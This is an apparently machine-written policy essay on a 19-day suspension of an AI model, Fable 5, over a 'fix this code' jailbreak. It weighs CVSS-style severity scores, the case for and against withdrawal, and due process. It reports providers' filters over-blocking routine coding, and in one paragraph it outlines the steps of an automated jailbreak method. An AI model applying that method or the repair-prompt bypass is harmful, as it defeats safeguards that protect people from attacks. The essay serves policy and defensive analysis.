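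Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which is close to Anthropic's draft. The idea has gained more backers since July, but the proposal doesn't require companies to report their scores or governments to wait for them. OpenAI was still using its own severity criteria when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September.

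### How would the Fable 5 jailbreak score?

| Criterion | If Anthropic is right | If the administration is right | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, or close to it | High | Trying the technique on flaws that weaker models can't find |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked only routine repair work | High, because it unlocked most of Mythos's hacking abilities | Trying it on other software and other steps of an attack |
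| Ease of weaponization | Low to middling, because of the manual steps | High | Amazon's record of how much work people did |
| Discoverability | High | High | Little here is in dispute |

Discoverability is high on either account because programmers routinely type "fix this code". The draft is slightly inconsistent on this point because it supports two different scores. A trusted reporter was keeping the technique confidential, which by itself would mean a score of zero, but the technique was so easy to find that it was effectively public, which would mean the maximum. By the following Monday the three words were in the news, so the zero would no longer have applied.

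Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as "narrow" is questionable because the draft measures breadth by targets as well as tasks. The technique unlocked few kinds of task, but the prompt doesn't mention any particular software, so it might work on many programs.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain doesn't justify restricting a whole product, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's tests on weaker models are strong evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker no new capability.

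But those tests don't show what the technique could have produced from harder code. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, and the fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. If someone asked Fable 5 to fix a widely used program containing a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, and the filter let the request through, the answer might reveal the flaw. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, but the only tests it describes used the flaws in the report.

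The jailbreak could therefore be level 0 or near the top of the scale, depending on the result of an experiment that a government laboratory with access to both models could probably have run in a few days. Anthropic's later conduct fits the lower score, since by September it was letting every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

### The case for withdrawing a product

When officials have to decide quickly on poor evidence, they have reason to favour suspension, because a provider can restore a chatbot within hours but no one can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Suppose that suspending a product costs its users $10 million a day, and that a jailbreak might lead to an attack causing $10 billion of damage. A day's suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 0.1 percentage points, so officials wouldn't need to be confident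 that the jailbreak was serious.

Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class hacking abilities were too dangerous to give to the public, so Sacks could fairly argue that a way around the safeguards on such a model was clearly serious. If the government had ignored a warning from one of the world's largest cloud companies and an attack had followed, it would have found it very hard to justify its inaction.

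Suspending the product also makes more sense when a jailbreak spreads easily. A provider can close the account of one person who is misusing a jailbreak, but if it is a short sentence that anybody can copy, thousands of accounts may be using it within a day, and the provider can't withdraw it once people know it.

Blocking that one sentence may not help for long either, because an attacker with an automated tool can search for another jailbreak after every patch. CNAS describes one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. It starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses and scrambles their text until some get through. It also adds attack text to the prompts, using the share that get through as a score for improving that text. The method then gradually removes the scrambling, adjusting the attack text to keep the score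 up, until the readable prompts work too.

The case for restricting a whole product is strongest when the provider has no targeted fix. In January 2026, ordinary requests to Grok produced harmful edits of real people's photographs, and X had no filter that reliably stopped them. Switching off the feature for everyone was better than letting the harm continue. The prompt "Fix this code" posed a similar problem, since attackers and honest programmers would type the same words.

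### The case against it

Anthropic warned that nearly all new releases would stop if the government held every company to the standard of withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes independent support for this warning, a mathematical proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted Anthropic to build safeguards nobody could bypass. No provider can meet that standard, so a government that applied it could take any model off the market whenever it chose.

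The government could also choose which company to punish. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. That is a coherent reason for treating Anthropic differently, but the government was already in a bitter dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. A published score, produced before the order, would have made his denial easier to believe.

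Withdrawing one product does little if attackers can use another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of how much it cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not reliably jailbroken. FAR.AI published this in late July, after Fable 5 had its stricter filter, so the result doesn't show that the version the government shut down was secure. It does suggest that an attacker driven away from Fable 5 could have used a model that was easier to jailbreak.

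The shutdown also took tools away from defenders. The UK institute estimated in July that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If that is right, the 19-day shutdown took up about 9% to 16% of the time defenders have before everyone gets similar abilities. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so only the work that needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5 stopped. But that was presumably the work on the hardest flaws, and Anthropic had already vetted the partners who lost Mythos 5.

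Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and she was at least partly right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she cites Anthropic's admission that the new filter flags more routine coding and debugging. The filter blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, which is impressive if the technique was dangerous, but if it was an ordinary repair request, that figure partly measures how much ordinary repair work the filter now stops. She also thinks every US provider is now under pressure to install oversensitive filters so that the government doesn't single it out next.

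Severe restrictions can also change who reports jailbreaks, and to whom. Researchers already have some reason to keep minor jailbreaks private if reporting them leads to a stricter filter, and they have more reason if a report could take the whole model offline. A company that wants a rival's product taken offline has a reason to report jailbreaks, and it needs to find only one in a product that is bound to have some. There is no evidence that Amazon or the other companies acted for that reason, but a rule for restricting products should still work when a company does.

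Providers bear some of the blame for this, because their reporting channels are often weak. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and promise nothing. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so less well-connected researchers probably fare worse. A tester treated this way has good reason to report to a government instead. Anthropic has since said it will monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

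### When a product-wide restriction is reasonable

The threat of irreversible harm is a good reason to act quickly, but not to act without any evidence. Before withdrawing a product, a government or provider should know that someone other than the reporter has reproduced the jailbreak, and have some sign that it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. If they need time to check, they can suspend the product very briefly. They should test harder targets than the reporter tried, because otherwise they will learn only what has already leaked.

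The decision-maker should also rule out narrower measures before restricting a whole product. In June, Anthropic could perhaps have sent all coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days. This would have frustrated programmers, but it would have stopped the technique from working and let students and novelists keep using Fable 5. Rerouting was no longer an option once the order barred foreigners from using the model for any purpose.

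A provider needs enough detail to reproduce the problem and enough time to respond. An unexplained 90-minute deadline gives it neither, and forces it to either shut down a product without verifying the problem or appear not to care. If publishing the jailbreak would be dangerous, the government can brief the provider in confidence and tell the public only how severe the jailbreak is and which uses it affects. Users should hear what has stopped working and when they can expect more news.

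Any suspension should expire unless someone can justify renewing it. If the jailbreak in the earlier example creates a one in 100 chance each day of the $10 billion attack, suspension prevents $100 million of expected damage a day and costs $10 million. Once the provider has a filter that blocks 99% of attempts, another day's suspension prevents only about $1 million of expected damage and still costs $10 million, so the product should return as soon as the filter is ready and tested. Anthropic's account doesn't include the date its new filter reached that point, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 19 days were spent on engineering and how many on negotiation.

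An independent reviewer should then examine the decision and be able to reverse it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed export controls for AI that the public uses over the internet. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Such a law could require officials to publish their severity score afterwards, with the evidence they can safely release. It should hold providers to the same rule when they tighten a filter in response to a jailbreak, since a temporary block on harmless work can easily become permanent if nobody has to justify it later.
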